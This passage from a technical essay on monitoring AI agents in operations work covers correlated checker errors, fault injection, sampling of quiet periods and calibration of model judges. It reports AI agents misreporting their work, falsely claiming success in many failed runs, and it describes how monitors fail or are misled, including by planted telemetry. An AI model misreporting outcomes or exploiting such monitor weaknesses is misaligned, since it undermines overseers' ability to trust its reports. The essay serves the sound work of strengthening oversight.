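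Kumar and colleagues conclude that greater capability made the agent less likely to report its failures. Two agents are too few to show this, especially since they ran on different software. The stronger agent also had a preliminary stage that correctly refused 20 impossible tasks, which left it fewer failures to report.

False claims of success are common elsewhere, but the rate depends heavily on the setting. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) found that agents claimed success in 45–48% of their failures in some customer-service tasks, but in only 3% of their failures in telecom tasks where the customer could also make changes. Coding agents claimed success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they stated an outcome. A company would have to measure the rate for its own agents and tasks.

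Kumar and colleagues propose an alarm based on the agent's behavior, such as how much text it produces and how the screen changes, rather than on its claims. The alarm caught 42.3% of the stronger agent's failures, typically 31 steps before the end, and went off in 6.6% of successful runs. It caught none of the failures in media-player and document tasks, where the agent tended to fail quickly and without visible trouble.

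An outcome check tests the result rather than relying on the agent's report. *InfraBench* (2026) includes a repair task based on a real incident at a university computing centre, where a rebuilt server's identity no longer matched the central registry. Some agents saw the status "approved" and stopped, although the registry still held the outdated record. Fifteen checks on the system itself revealed this, as well as cases where agents had restored the service but left the incident marked as open. Fu and colleagues likewise graded the repaired application, not the agent's report.

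These studies use outcome checks to decide which runs succeeded, so they cannot show how often the checks are wrong. They also don't measure how many false claims a company would catch with its own outcome checks. Outcome checks are useful because they test what the company cares about. The shop wants every order to have a payment, and a short database query can count the orders that lack one. On the night of the error page, the query would have counted all 181,204. If the shop can write that query, it may need an agent only to investigate the mismatches, not to make the comparison.

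## Shared mistakes and independent checks

A company that doubts an agent's work can have a second agent check it. If both agents tend to make the same mistakes, the second finds few additional faults, but people feel safer because the work has passed two checks.

Suppose the shop's payments guide contains the line "the provider fills in a missing currency code", which stopped being true last year. The agent that writes the checkout code reads the guide and omits the currency code. The agent that writes monitors reads the same guide and sees no reason to watch foreign payments separately. When failures rise, the triage agent finds log lines about a missing currency code, consults the guide and dismisses them as harmless. The three agents agree, but they all relied on the same outdated line. Replacing one agent's model with a better one might not help, because the new model would read the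 same guide.

### How often two checks miss the same fault

Suppose each of two checks misses a share m of faults. To measure how far their misses coincide, give each check a score of 1 for every fault it misses and 0 for every fault it catches. The correlation r between the two sets of scores is 0 if the checks miss faults independently and 1 if they miss exactly the same ones. The share of faults that both miss is:

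m² + r·m(1 − m)

The m² term is the share of faults both checks would miss if their misses were independent, and the rest is the excess due to shared mistakes. If each check misses 20% of faults, both miss 4% when they are independent, 12% when r is 0.5, and 20% when r is 1. Adding the second check reduces misses by 16 percentage points when the checks are independent, but by only eight when r is 0.5. In general, a correlation of r reduces the second check's benefit by the fraction r.

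Assuming that checks are independent underestimates their combined miss rate by a larger factor when each check misses few faults. Two independent checks that each miss 2% of faults would together miss 0.04%. If their misses have a correlation of r = 0.5, they together miss 1.02%, about 25 times as many. A team that multiplies two small miss rates to show that its monitoring is safe could be wrong by that factor.

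### From programmers to language models

Engineers once hoped to make software reliable by having several teams write the same program separately and taking a majority vote on each result. This works well only if the programs fail on different inputs. Knight and Leveson tested this in 1986, in an experiment that Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) recount and repeat in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*. Twenty-seven programmers at two universities, who did not communicate with one another, each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. When run on a million random inputs, the programs failed on the same ones far more often than chance would explain. Later analysis traced most of these joint failures to a few kinds of mistake, mainly in geometry.

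Ron and colleagues gave the original specification to coding agents, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the 200 screening tests. At least two programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if their failures were independent. Using different agent products did little to prevent shared failures. When two programs from different products both had failures, more than half of such pairs failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common mistake was to calculate the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them.

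Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group of three. However, one very bad program caused more than half of the 387, and a vote easily overrules a single bad program. About a third of the groups still failed, on average 416 times each and never more than 419 times. Such similar counts suggest that nearly all of these groups contained two programs with the same mistake.

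The result also holds for a wider range of tasks. Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve models solve 224 programming problems (*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, 2026). A vote among five programs raised the share of correct results from 88% to 91%, which was 44% of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. When one model wrote all five, the vote achieved only 24% of the possible gain. Changing the wording of the prompt made almost no difference, so a team gains little by giving one model two roles, such as "author" and "sceptical reviewer". Failures also coincided more on unusual inputs, such as the largest value allowed, and a monitor is most likely to be needed in those situations.

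Judging someone else's work might be different from writing code, but models share errors there too. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven model families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The average correlation between their errors was 0.39. For k judges, the number of independent judges that would carry the same information is:

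k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By this measure, Kohli's nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent ones, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise that above 2.6. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would almost never have been wrong together. Some of these shared errors may be due to the test, which includes many sentences on which people disagree and counts the majority view of 100 people as correct, so a model that gives the minority's reading is not necessarily mistaken.

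Other recent measurements vary, but none comes close to independence. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten openly available models provided as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which implies a correlation of about 0.2. In *SynthAVE* (2026), where models checked labels for an online shop's products, the correlation was 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families. The table applies these correlations to two checks that each miss 20% of faults.

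| Source of the correlation | r | Faults that both checks miss |
|---|---|---|
| Independent checks | 0 | 4.0% |
| *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.21 | 7.3% |
| *SynthAVE*, different families | 0.34 | 9.4% |
| Kohli | 0.39 | 10.2% |
| *SynthAVE*, same family | 0.53 | 12.5% |

These studies did not involve production faults, and they counted all wrong answers, not only misses, so the last column is an illustration. It suggests that choosing a checker from another model family is worthwhile, but that in two of the three studies this would still leave more than twice as many joint misses as independent errors would.

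More accurate models may not prevent shared mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen at random. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after controlling for shared developers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a vote among 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best model alone was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but a vote cannot identify which one.

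### Tests written from faulty code

Models also share mistakes when one reads another's work before writing checks for it. Ramp's agents read each code change and then write monitors for it. If the code is based on a misunderstanding, the agent may write a monitor that treats the resulting behaviour as correct.

In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured this effect for tests. They had five models solve programming tasks, kept faulty solutions that were hard to detect, and asked the models for tests. Tests written before any code exposed 25% of the faults, compared with 14% for tests written after the faulty code. Asking the model to reason step by step did not remove the effect. *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026) found that only about 3% of the tests that models wrote from faulty code failed on that code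 and passed on the corrected version.

A team could therefore have one agent state what the service must do, based on the business requirement, before another agent turns that statement into a query. The second agent would need to see the code or telemetry to find the right metric names, but it would not decide what counts as a failure. This would reduce shared mistakes but not eliminate them. In the study by Konstantinou and colleagues, even the tests that models wrote before seeing any code missed three-quarters of the faults, perhaps because the models had misunderstood the task in the same way both times.

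### Lessons that an agent should not have learned

An agent that keeps notes can also pass a mistake to its own later runs. In *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents*, Somarouthu, a developer on the team that monitors the servers behind Amazon's coding product Kiro, describes an agent that helps with this work. The agent completes about 250 investigations a month, with a median time of 13.6 minutes. When an engineer corrects the agent, the software stores the correction as a lesson and adds it to every future session.

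The software originally stored whatever text was waiting when a session ended. If the session was interrupted, that text could be a raw comment from an incident ticket, such as someone's guess about the cause. The agent then read the comment as established advice in later sessions. At 250 investigations a month, one bad lesson reaches nearly 60 investigations in a week. The team now checks that each lesson has the required format before storing it, and a nightly job removes unsuitable ones. Somarouthu does not report how many bad lessons the agent stored or whether they led to wrong diagnoses.

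A format check would stop a raw comment but accept a false lesson with every field filled in. To catch false lessons, the team would have to record where each lesson came from and have someone check the lesson against the cause eventually found for the incident. Documents need the same checks. One outdated line in the Kiro team's reference material affected several tickets before a person noticed. The agent now also corrects documents that have misled it, but a wrong correction would spread as quickly as a good one.

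For difficult decisions, the Kiro agent asks models from three companies and gathers more evidence if they disagree. This is sensible because disagreement proves that at least one model is wrong. Agreement is weaker evidence that they are right, especially if all three received the same outdated line.

### An observer with its own bugs

Wu, whose personal assistant turned an error page into a news story, added a model that reviews the assistant's messages each day. This observer found real problems, including an invented claim, but it also had two bugs. One was a wrong file path, and the other was in how it sampled messages, which led it to report that a complete message had been cut off.

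A false report of that kind at least attracts attention, but a worse fault in another part of Wu's system went unnoticed for months. A program ran hundreds of small checks whose code it read from a configuration file. For 67 of them, the code was in a field with a different name from the one the program looked for, so the program ran an empty piece of code, which cannot fail, and recorded a pass. Wu discovered this only after breaking something on purpose to test a new check, which passed anyway.

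The observer and the 67 checks were supposed to find faults elsewhere in the system, but they too depended on file paths and field names. An added checker is therefore another component that can fail, and its failures are hard to see if it normally reports "no problems".

### Trust in reassuring tool reports

An agent that checks another program's work often reads that program's own report. According to Liu and Gao (2026) in *Trusting the Tool*, whether the agent questions the report depends on what the report claims. They asked models to judge whether functions were safe, using 916 pairs that each contained a function with a security flaw and its repaired version.

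Along with the code, the models usually received notes from an analyser, a conventional program that lists risky operations and the safeguards around them, such as a check on a number's range before the code uses it. In some cases the researchers replaced true notes with a false assurance that a missing safeguard existed, or a false alarm that an existing safeguard was missing. A model could disprove either one by reading the function. Eleven model configurations carried out 16,572 audits in total, though most configurations received only some of the functions and kinds of notes.

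Deepseek-chat detected 75% of the flawed functions when given true notes and 64% when given false assurances about the same operations. Four of the seven models that Liu and Gao added later also detected significantly fewer flaws when given false assurances, with drops of 13 to 19 percentage points. False alarms did not significantly reduce the accuracy of any configuration. They raised the share of repaired functions that deepseek-chat correctly classified as safe from 67% to 79%, apparently because the model looked for the safeguard and found it.

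Deepseek-chat disputed 80% of the false alarms but only 28% of the false assurances. Lack of ability explains little of this gap, because the model refuted 76% of the claims in false assurances and 79% of those in false alarms when the researchers asked it to check each claim separately. It seems to investigate after an alarm but look elsewhere after an assurance. The pattern resembles the errors of omission that Skitka observed in students.

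Liu and Gao tried several remedies. Rewording each assurance as a claim to verify raised detection by 18 points on the functions they had used to choose the wording, but only from 38% to 45% on new functions, which could be chance. Checking the claims in a separate step worked better. The auditing model then received the notes and a list of the claims that the code contradicted. On new functions with false assurances, deepseek-chat's detection rate rose from 54% to 66%. A second model's rate rose from 78% to 84%, which could also be chance.

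When deepseek-chat checked the analyser's true warnings in a separate step, it wrongly refuted 45% of them, compared with 2% of true assurances. Teams should therefore use this method to question reports that something is healthy, and be much more careful about letting it dismiss alerts.

The study tested models on isolated functions, with notes that the researchers had made up. An on-call agent reads reports such as "backup complete" or a green status page and often cannot see the evidence behind them, so it would probably have more trouble refuting a false report than those models did. Outsiders can also plant misleading telemetry to steer an agent towards a wrong conclusion.

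### What makes a check independent

An independent check does not share the model, data or assumptions of the thing it checks. Switching to another company's model changes only one of these. To test for independence, a team can take a fault that would make its existing monitor fail and ask whether the new check would fail for the same reason.

A probe that acts as a user does not depend on the service's own telemetry. The shop could have a script buy a test item every minute and then confirm that both the order and the payment exist. The script would detect a failed purchase even if an engineer had renamed the metric for failed payments. But a probe tests only the route its author chose. The 14:00 release broke foreign payments, so a probe with a domestic card would have succeeded every time. An agent writing the probe might well choose a domestic card if it had read the outdated payments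 guide.

Probes are also slow to detect faults that affect few purchases. If 5% of purchases fail at random, a probe that runs once a minute takes 20 minutes on average to encounter a failure. Teams often wait for two failures in a row to avoid false alarms, which would take seven hours on average.

Hand-written monitors on critical paths, the few processes a company cannot do without, add a person's understanding of the business. An engineer at the shop might write rules that every accepted payment must lead to an order within a minute and that every region must have sales. She should write them before seeing the agent's monitors, so that those don't influence her view of what can go wrong. Research on forecasting gives some reason to expect human judgement to help. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three models, and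 gives 0.1 to 0.3 as typical among human forecasters. However, that comparison does not show how closely people's errors match those of models, and the programmers in Knight and Leveson's experiment made many mistakes in common.

A hand-written rule can fail together with the agent's monitor if both rely on the same data. For example, if both read the same failure counter, renaming that counter disables both. A rule that compares orders with the payment provider's records would avoid this. An engineer can keep only a few hand-written rules up to date, so they cannot replace the hundreds of monitors an agent might write for less important details.

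A heartbeat shows that a monitor is still running. The monitor records the time after each run, and a separate program raises an alert if the latest time is too old. Wu added one after a monitoring script had stopped running and nobody noticed for seven days. The separate program should run on other machines and send its alerts by another route. During a nine-hour outage of the software that delivered Wu's messages, a filter for quiet hours blocked both alert channels, including the one for emergencies. Since then, Wu's rule has been that an alert about a failed system must not travel through that system.

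A heartbeat cannot show that a monitor is checking anything useful. The 67 empty checks ran on schedule and would have produced normal heartbeats. The program that reads the heartbeats can fail too, and so can any program added to watch it. A team has to end this chain of monitors somewhere, for example with an outside service that calls an engineer if it receives no signal from the company for ten minutes.

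No-data alerts, such as the absence alerts in Prometheus, detect when a monitor's input stops, just as heartbeats detect when the monitor itself stops. They cannot show that the data is correct, and where gaps in the data are normal, they have to wait a long time before firing. If a region averages one payment attempt every ten minutes at night, arriving at random, more than a third of the gaps between attempts will exceed ten minutes. To limit false alarms to one gap in a thousand, the alert would have to wait 69 minutes. A probe that makes a purchase in that region every minute solves much of this problem, because any longer gap is then suspicious.

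### A separate verdict for "unknown"

The remaining measure is to let a check return "unknown", so that missing data no longer looks like a healthy system.

Runtime verification, which builds monitors from precise logical formulas, commonly uses a third verdict besides pass and fail. For example, a rule may require every accepted payment to lead to an order within 60 seconds. If there is no order after 20 seconds, the payment has neither satisfied nor broken the rule, and the monitor can report the result as inconclusive. The payment passes if the order arrives in time and fails if 60 seconds go by without one. Operations teams also need the third verdict because order records may never reach the monitor. In that case the result should stay "unknown" after the 60 seconds, because the monitor cannot distinguish a missing order from a missing record.

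The benefit can be large. The monitor described earlier that detects 40% of faults is silent in 300 faulty hours and 9,310 healthy hours out of 10,000. Suppose its data is missing in 250 of those faulty hours and 100 of the healthy ones. If it reports these 350 hours as "unknown" and the other silent hours as "healthy", the chance of a fault is 71% when it reports "unknown" and 0.5% when it reports "healthy". The chance was 3.1% when the monitor was silent in both cases. The monitor still detects only 40% of faults, but engineers can now check the hours reported as "unknown".

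A check has to distinguish between finding nothing and being unable to look. Wu's diagnostic tools, which had returned empty output when macOS blocked them, now save error messages separately and label a blocked request as "denied". Programs that summarise results must preserve the distinction too. An audit in the same system counted only checks with the status "fail", so it missed checks that had crashed and had the status "error", and it reported that every rule held.

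Release software that installs a new version when no alert appears should pause on an "unknown" verdict, since otherwise the verdict changes nothing. If data is often missing, engineers will tire of the pauses and may set the software to continue anyway. A model that issues the verdict can also be overconfident. When deepseek-chat checked the false assurances in the study by Liu and Gao, it marked 14% of them as unclear but confirmed another 10% as true.

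## Testing agents and the monitors that depend on them

Before the shop lets a triage agent close alerts without asking an engineer, it needs to know how often the agent would close an alert about a real fault. It also needs to know whether its monitors would detect the fault, because the agent cannot act on faults that don't trigger an alert.

### Five kinds of test

The team can start with tests that put no customers at risk and let the agent near live alerts only at the end.

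| Test | What the team does | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Gives the agent the recorded evidence from past incidents | Whether a new version handles known incidents better than the old one | How the agent handles faults that nobody noticed |
| Fault injection | Causes a known fault in a running system | Whether the monitor fires, and whether the agent finds and repairs the fault | How either copes with faults the team did not think of |
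| Cases with no fault | Gives the agent false alarms and healthy periods | How often the agent invents a fault | How often it misses one |
| Repeated runs | Runs the same case many times | Whether a pass was luck | Whether the case resembles real work |
| Parallel operation | Lets the agent judge live alerts while engineers decide as before | How the agent does on current alerts | How engineers behave once they rely on it |

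### Replay at Datadog

Datadog, which sells monitoring software, has an agent called Bits Investigation that looks for the causes of incidents. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton explains why the company's ordinary tests were not enough. Before the agent's release, the team added a feature that took the name of the affected service from the monitor and gave it to the agent at the start of an investigation. This helped in a handful of test cases, but in other investigations it pulled in a lot of irrelevant data, which confused the agent. Nothing crashed and no test failed, so the team found out only when investigations inside Datadog began to go wrong on a large scale.

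The team had also tested each of the agent's tools separately. Those tests could not reveal the problem, because an agent can get correct data from every tool and still combine it into a wrong conclusion. Rerunning old investigations on the live system didn't work either, since the system had changed and the old telemetry had expired.

Datadog therefore built a library of replayable cases. Each contains the true cause, which the agent never sees, and a snapshot of the signals available at the time. If a program ran out of memory, for example, the snapshot preserves the queries that lead to its memory metrics, its logs and the list of recent releases.

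The first snapshots contained only signals connected with the cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations. After the team added irrelevant components, such as services that belonged to the same team or had similar names, the pass rate fell by roughly 11%. The library also shrank by 35%, because the team had to discard many early cases and could not recover the expired telemetry. A company that plans to test an agent later should start saving broad snapshots now.

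In *SREGym*, Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of irrelevant signals by giving agents 90 problems in live demonstration systems, with and without brief, harmless disturbances elsewhere in the system. The disturbances lowered the share of correct diagnoses for all four combinations of agent and model; Claude Code's fell from 72.6% to 62.6%. The agents tended to treat the first plausible anomaly as the fault. Some found evidence of the real cause but discarded it because it did not fit the disturbance they were investigating.

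Datadog now makes most new cases from customers' feedback on investigations. Bits turns the feedback into a proposed cause, and people review the cases that receive low confidence scores. This cut the time to validate a case by more than 95% and lets the company run tens of thousands of scenarios every week. But the agent also helps write the answers it is later graded on. If Bits misreads an incident and the customer's comment is too vague to correct it, the library records the misreading as the correct answer. Barton mentions studies that compared these answers with human judgement but gives no results.

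Each investigation also starts with an alert or a request from a person, so the library has no faults that everyone missed. If an agent keeps notes, the team has to remove those written after the incident, or the agent can look up the answer.

A recording also doesn't change when an agent attempts a repair. In the live systems of Clark and colleagues, agents repaired the fault in 22% to 62% of the runs in which their first diagnosis was wrong, sometimes because they saw that the problem persisted and tried something else. However, live tests need a strict definition of "repaired". Clark and colleagues point out that a script that only restarts programs can "solve" 8 of 18 repair tasks in an older benchmark, because restarting clears the alert without fixing the defect.

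### Cases with no fault and cases with no answer

The shop's own test cases need false alarms and healthy periods for the same reason benchmarks do. But with a single overall score, an agent that closes too many real alerts can offset those errors by closing false ones. The shop should therefore report both the share of real alerts the agent closes and the share of false alarms it passes on.

Testing an agent also requires more fault-free cases than researchers often use. *From Detection to Action* (2026), a study of agents that control industrial process equipment, ran ten fault-free trials per model for each system before testing with faults. Even if an agent makes no mistakes in those ten trials, it could still act wrongly in up to 26% of fault-free runs, because an agent with that error rate has a 5% chance of passing all ten.

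Some test cases should have no answer. *The Abstention Protocol* (2026) describes CoreSec, a system that diagnoses faults in data-centre networks and declines to name a cause when the evidence is missing or contradictory. It then blocks automatic repairs and sends the incident to an engineer with a summary. Roughly 60% of these abstentions come from gaps in the telemetry and 39% from conflicting signals. A team can easily create a test case with missing evidence by taking an incident that its agent solves and deleting the decisive log, after which a trustworthy agent should no longer name the cause.

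### Repeated runs

A language model can investigate the same alert twice and reach different conclusions, so one successful run is weak evidence of reliability. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent ran five times on each of 87 tasks. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. An average score can hide this variation. In *AgentLens* (2026), a coding agent's total score averaged 67.3 out of 100 over five runs, with a standard deviation of only 0.94, but 16 of the 32 test points behind the score passed in some runs and failed in others.

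Suppose the shop's agent wrongly closes a particular kind of alert one time in five. If the team replays such alerts to test the agent, the chance of seeing no mistake is 80% after one replay and 33% after five. It falls below 5% only after 14.

Researchers often report consistency as pass^k, the probability that an agent succeeds in all of k attempts. If it succeeded in c of n trial runs, the estimate is the number of ways to choose k runs from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. *AgentWorld* (2026) gives the example of eight successes in ten runs, for which pass^8 is 1/45, or 2.2%, and treats this as the chance that eight users in a row will be satisfied. Ten runs are far too few to estimate that chance. An agent with a true success rate of 80% would succeed eight times in a row 17% of the time. The number of runs should be much larger than k.

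### Parallel operation

In the last test before the agent gets any authority, it judges every live alert and records its decision while engineers handle the alerts as usual. The team then reviews the cases where the agent and the engineers disagreed. This tests the agent on the current system, including its noise, without letting its wrong decisions do harm.

The trial is slow, however. A shop with 100 real alerts a year needs about seven months to collect 59, and the agent would have to escalate all 59 before the team could say, with 95% confidence, that it closes fewer than 5% of real alerts. The team also has to check some alerts that both the agent and the engineers dismissed, because both may have been wrong. The engineers still look at every alert during the trial, so the trial cannot show how much less carefully they will look afterwards.

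Published measurements from such trials are scarce, though withholding authority from agents is a common principle. In the slides *Modernizing Incident Response with LLMs, RAG and the MCP*, Papapanagiotou proposes that agents at Amazon should only read data by default. Any change would require a preview, a reason, a ticket link and a person's confirmation. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) recommends widening an agent's authority one step at a time within one class of actions, and not counting success in one class as evidence for another. An agent that has proved good at closing duplicate alerts should therefore start again from the first step before it may change thresholds.

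### Breaking the system to test the monitor

The only direct way to find out whether a monitor can fire is to cause the fault it is supposed to detect. For the shop's payments monitor, the test could go like this:

1. The engineer writes down the fault, the alert she expects and the time it should take: foreign payments without a currency code, an alert on the on-call phone, six minutes.
2. She checks that the monitor is quiet.
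3. She installs a version of the checkout service that leaves out the currency code, either on a full copy of the system or on a small part of the live one.
4. She places a foreign order herself to confirm that it really fails.
5. She waits for the phone to ring. An alert that appears on a dashboard but reaches nobody counts as a miss.
6. She restores the old version and confirms that the alert closes.

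Writing a high number into the failure metric and seeing whether the phone rings is easier than injecting a fault into the live system. This tests the alert rule and its delivery, but it would succeed even if the service had stopped writing to that metric. Engineers who inject faults also need to limit the damage. *Resilient Microservices* (2025), a review of recovery methods, advises starting with a small part of the system and having a way to undo the change.

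Wu requires a version of this test in the personal assistant described earlier, where every new check has to report a violation introduced on purpose. One such test exposed the 67 checks that had been executing empty strings, about one in twelve of the 827 that the system had by the end of the study. The practice also exposed checks that searched the code for a phrase and found it in their own text, and tests whose sample data contained the same wrong assumption as the program.

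A working check still covers only the problems its author thought of. In Wu's audit of 15 incidents, the existing checks would have prevented none, though they gave partial early warning of two. In 12 cases, no check had ever covered that kind of problem. The checks added later would at least partly block 13 of the 15 incidents (87%) from recurring.

The 87% is a self-assessment, but Wu later tested the checks by introducing 16 faults into the system's code, ten based on known incidents and six aimed at suspected gaps. The checks caught all 16 only after Wu filled gaps that the first attempt had revealed.

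Checks based on past incidents are still useful for preventing repeats. In one case, Wu fixed a program that used a piece of code without loading it. Two days later, an automated tool introduced the same mistake in eight other programs because nothing checked for it. But a team whose checks all come from past incidents cannot count on them to catch a new kind of fault.

### Measuring a detection rate with injected faults

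A team can estimate the detection rate by injecting enough faults. *Towards Runtime Verification via Event Stream Processing in Cloud Computing Infrastructures* (2020) did this for monitoring rules in OpenStack, a widely used program for running cloud services. The researchers caused one fault at a time and cleaned up before the next. While the system carried out typical work, separate checks tested whether the virtual machines and disks it was supposed to create worked.

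The separate checks matter because some injected faults do no damage, and a monitor that doesn't report those has missed nothing. The researchers therefore counted only the experiments in which something had failed. The rules caught the failure in 79.38% of them, including some kinds of failure that OpenStack itself never reported. The rules did worse than OpenStack's own error messages only when OpenStack failed to create a storage volume, so the researchers could see where to add rules.

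The choice of faults determines what such a figure means. *Run-time Failure Detection via Non-intrusive Event Analysis* (2023) reports a later set of 637 experiments using common types of fault, chosen after an analysis of more than 179 problem reports from OpenStack's users and developers. The experiments therefore reflect faults that have occurred, though again only those that somebody noticed and reported.

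The rule for selecting test faults can also exclude those that produce few obvious errors. For the code and configuration faults in SRE-Marathon, Tian and colleagues compared the five minutes before each change with the five minutes after it. They accepted a fault only if it produced at least four server errors a minute, ten new error messages a minute or a restart. This is reasonable for a benchmark of agents, which need some sign to investigate. But the shop's missing currency code would have failed all three criteria, since the checkout page loaded normally and the service logged rejected payments as ordinary events. If a team tested its monitors only with faults that met such criteria, the measured detection rate would overstate how often the monitors catch the less obvious faults, which worry the team most.

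### Estimating misses from quiet periods

Fault injection doesn't measure how many real faults the monitors are missing now. To estimate that, the team has to examine periods when the monitors raised no alerts.

Suppose the shop's monitors caught 150 faults in a quarter. There were also 10,000 quiet periods, each an hour in which one service raised no alert. An engineer picks 300 of these periods at random, checks each using evidence the monitors do not use, such as the payment provider's records, and finds no faults.

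If a share q of all quiet periods contained a hidden fault, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be (1 − q)³⁰⁰. This is 4.9% for q = 1% and smaller for any larger q. The engineer can therefore say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of quiet periods hide a fault. Dividing 3 by the number of samples gives a good approximation of this upper bound. The bound assumes that she recognises every fault she looks at.

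If 1% of 10,000 periods contained a hidden fault, and each fault fell within one period, there would be 100 hidden faults. The monitors would then have caught only 150 of 250 faults, a detection rate of 60%. The true number of hidden faults may well be zero, but 300 clean samples are too few to show whether the monitors catch every fault or miss two in five.

The estimate improves slowly as the sample grows. To show that the detection rate is at least 95%, the engineer would have to rule out the possibility that eight or more faults are hidden, which would mean examining about 3,100 of the 10,000 periods. At ten minutes each, that would take more than 500 hours.

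Fault injection can establish a detection rate much faster than sampling quiet periods. If the team injects 59 faults and the monitors catch all of them, it can claim a detection rate of at least 95%, because monitors with a lower rate would have less than a 5% chance of catching all 59. That claim holds only for the kinds of fault from which the team drew the 59, and in Wu's audit most incidents were of a kind that nobody had considered. The team also needs to sample quiet periods, which can reveal such incidents. Sampling is not enough by itself, because its estimates are coarse and it cannot test whether the monitors would catch faults that did not occur that quarter, such as the loss of a whole region.

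### Weighting a stratified sample

An engineer can find more hidden faults for the same effort by looking where they are likely to be. She might divide the quiet periods into groups, called strata, and examine 100 from each.

| Stratum | Quiet periods | Examined | Faults found | Estimated hidden faults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hours | 9,000 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| First hours after a release | 900 | 100 | 2 | 18 |
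| Hours with missing telemetry | 100 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 10,000 | 300 | 12 | 28 |

The raw result, 12 faults in 300 periods, is 4%. Applied to all 10,000 periods, it would suggest 400 hidden faults and a detection rate of 27%. This is wrong because the engineer deliberately examined too many risky hours. She has to multiply the share of faults in each stratum by the number of periods in that stratum and then add the results:

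estimated hidden faults = Σ (periods in stratum × faults found / periods examined)

This gives 28 hidden faults and a detection rate of 150 in 178, or 84%.

The stratified sample found 12 faults to repair, where a simple random sample of 300 would probably have found one or none. But it leaves more doubt about the ordinary hours. With no faults in 100 samples, the upper bound for that stratum is about 3%, or 270 possible hidden faults in 9,000 periods. For a firm estimate of the detection rate, the team has to take most of its samples from this large stratum.

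### What a model judge has to see

Tens of thousands of replayed investigations produce more text than people can grade. A program can check each answer for an expected word, such as "drop" for a graph that shows traffic falling, an example from Papapanagiotou's slides. But an answer containing "there was no drop" would also pass, so teams often add a model judge, a language model that grades the answer. In the same example, the judge must check whether the answer identifies the drop.

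The judge needs the right answer to compare with the agent's diagnosis. Clark and colleagues give their judge the true cause, the diagnosis and nine yes-or-no questions. These cover whether the diagnosis names the right component, gets the details right and neither exaggerates nor understates the damage. A diagnosis passes if it meets the equivalent of seven of the nine. The separate questions also let the team see what the agent got wrong.

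A judge that grades individual steps needs to see what the agent did in each. Xia, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, found that this information can be missing without anyone noticing. Their software turned records of agents' work into text for the judge, but included only the agents' messages, not their tool calls. Many steps consist of a tool call and no message, so 53 of the 60 steps the judges had to assess were blank.

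The files passed every safeguard. Their hashes matched, which proves only that nobody had changed the files since the software wrote them, and two checking programs accepted them. When Xia and colleagues tested those programs with deliberate errors, both accepted a tool result that did not correspond to any tool call. One program also compared a hash with a second hash of the same text, so that check could never fail.

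The judges' answers did not reveal the problem either. When the text ended at the step in question, Claude Opus 5 mostly declined to judge the blank steps, which the evaluation counted as finding no error. Four other models often gave a verdict anyway. They marked between 7 and 22 of 27 blank steps as errors, although the agent had acted correctly in all 27. After the researchers restored the tool calls, Claude Opus 5 flagged 20 of 30 wrong steps, up from 2.

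The study covers one evaluation system, chosen because it had this fault, so it does not show how common such faults are. A team can still check for the fault with little work by feeding its software a step that consists only of a tool call, then looking for the call in the text the judge receives. The team should also count "cannot decide" separately from "no error".

### Calibrating a judge against people

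A team calibrates a judge by having people grade a sample of the same answers. The share of answers on which they agree can be misleading. Jarmak gives an example with 100 answers, in which the judge and a person both pass 85, both fail 5, and disagree on the other 10, half in each direction. They agree on 90%. But each passes 90 of the 100, so they would agree on 82% even if they graded independently of each other. Cohen's kappa measures how far agreement exceeds that level:

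kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here it is 0.08 / 0.18, or 0.44, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The judge caught only five of the ten answers that the person failed, which is the figure that matters most to an operations team.

Clark and colleagues had an expert grade 100 diagnoses. Their main judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, agreed with the expert on 95, for a kappa of 0.90. GPT-5.4 agreed with the expert on 85 and Kimi K2.5 on 88, yet these two agreed with each other on 97. The researchers take this as a sign that the checklist matters more than the choice of model. It also shows that two judges can agree on nearly every diagnosis and still share many mistakes, so adding a second judge does not replace having a person check the grades.

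The calibration sample needs enough wrong answers. In another of Jarmak's examples, only 2% of the items are defects, so a random sample of 100 contains about two. If the judge misses one of them, its measured detection rate falls from 100% to 50%. The team should include extra wrong answers and weight the results, as with the quiet periods.

Once the team knows the judge's error rates, it can correct the score. If the judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and a share b of the wrong ones, then:

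true share correct = (share accepted − b) / (a − b)

If a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, a score of 69% means that 60% of the agent's answers are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) develops a correction for these errors and adds confidence intervals. Uncorrected scores can look precise but be wrong. In one comparison in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026), the uncorrected 90% intervals never contained the true value when the judge was strongly biased.

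### How judges drift

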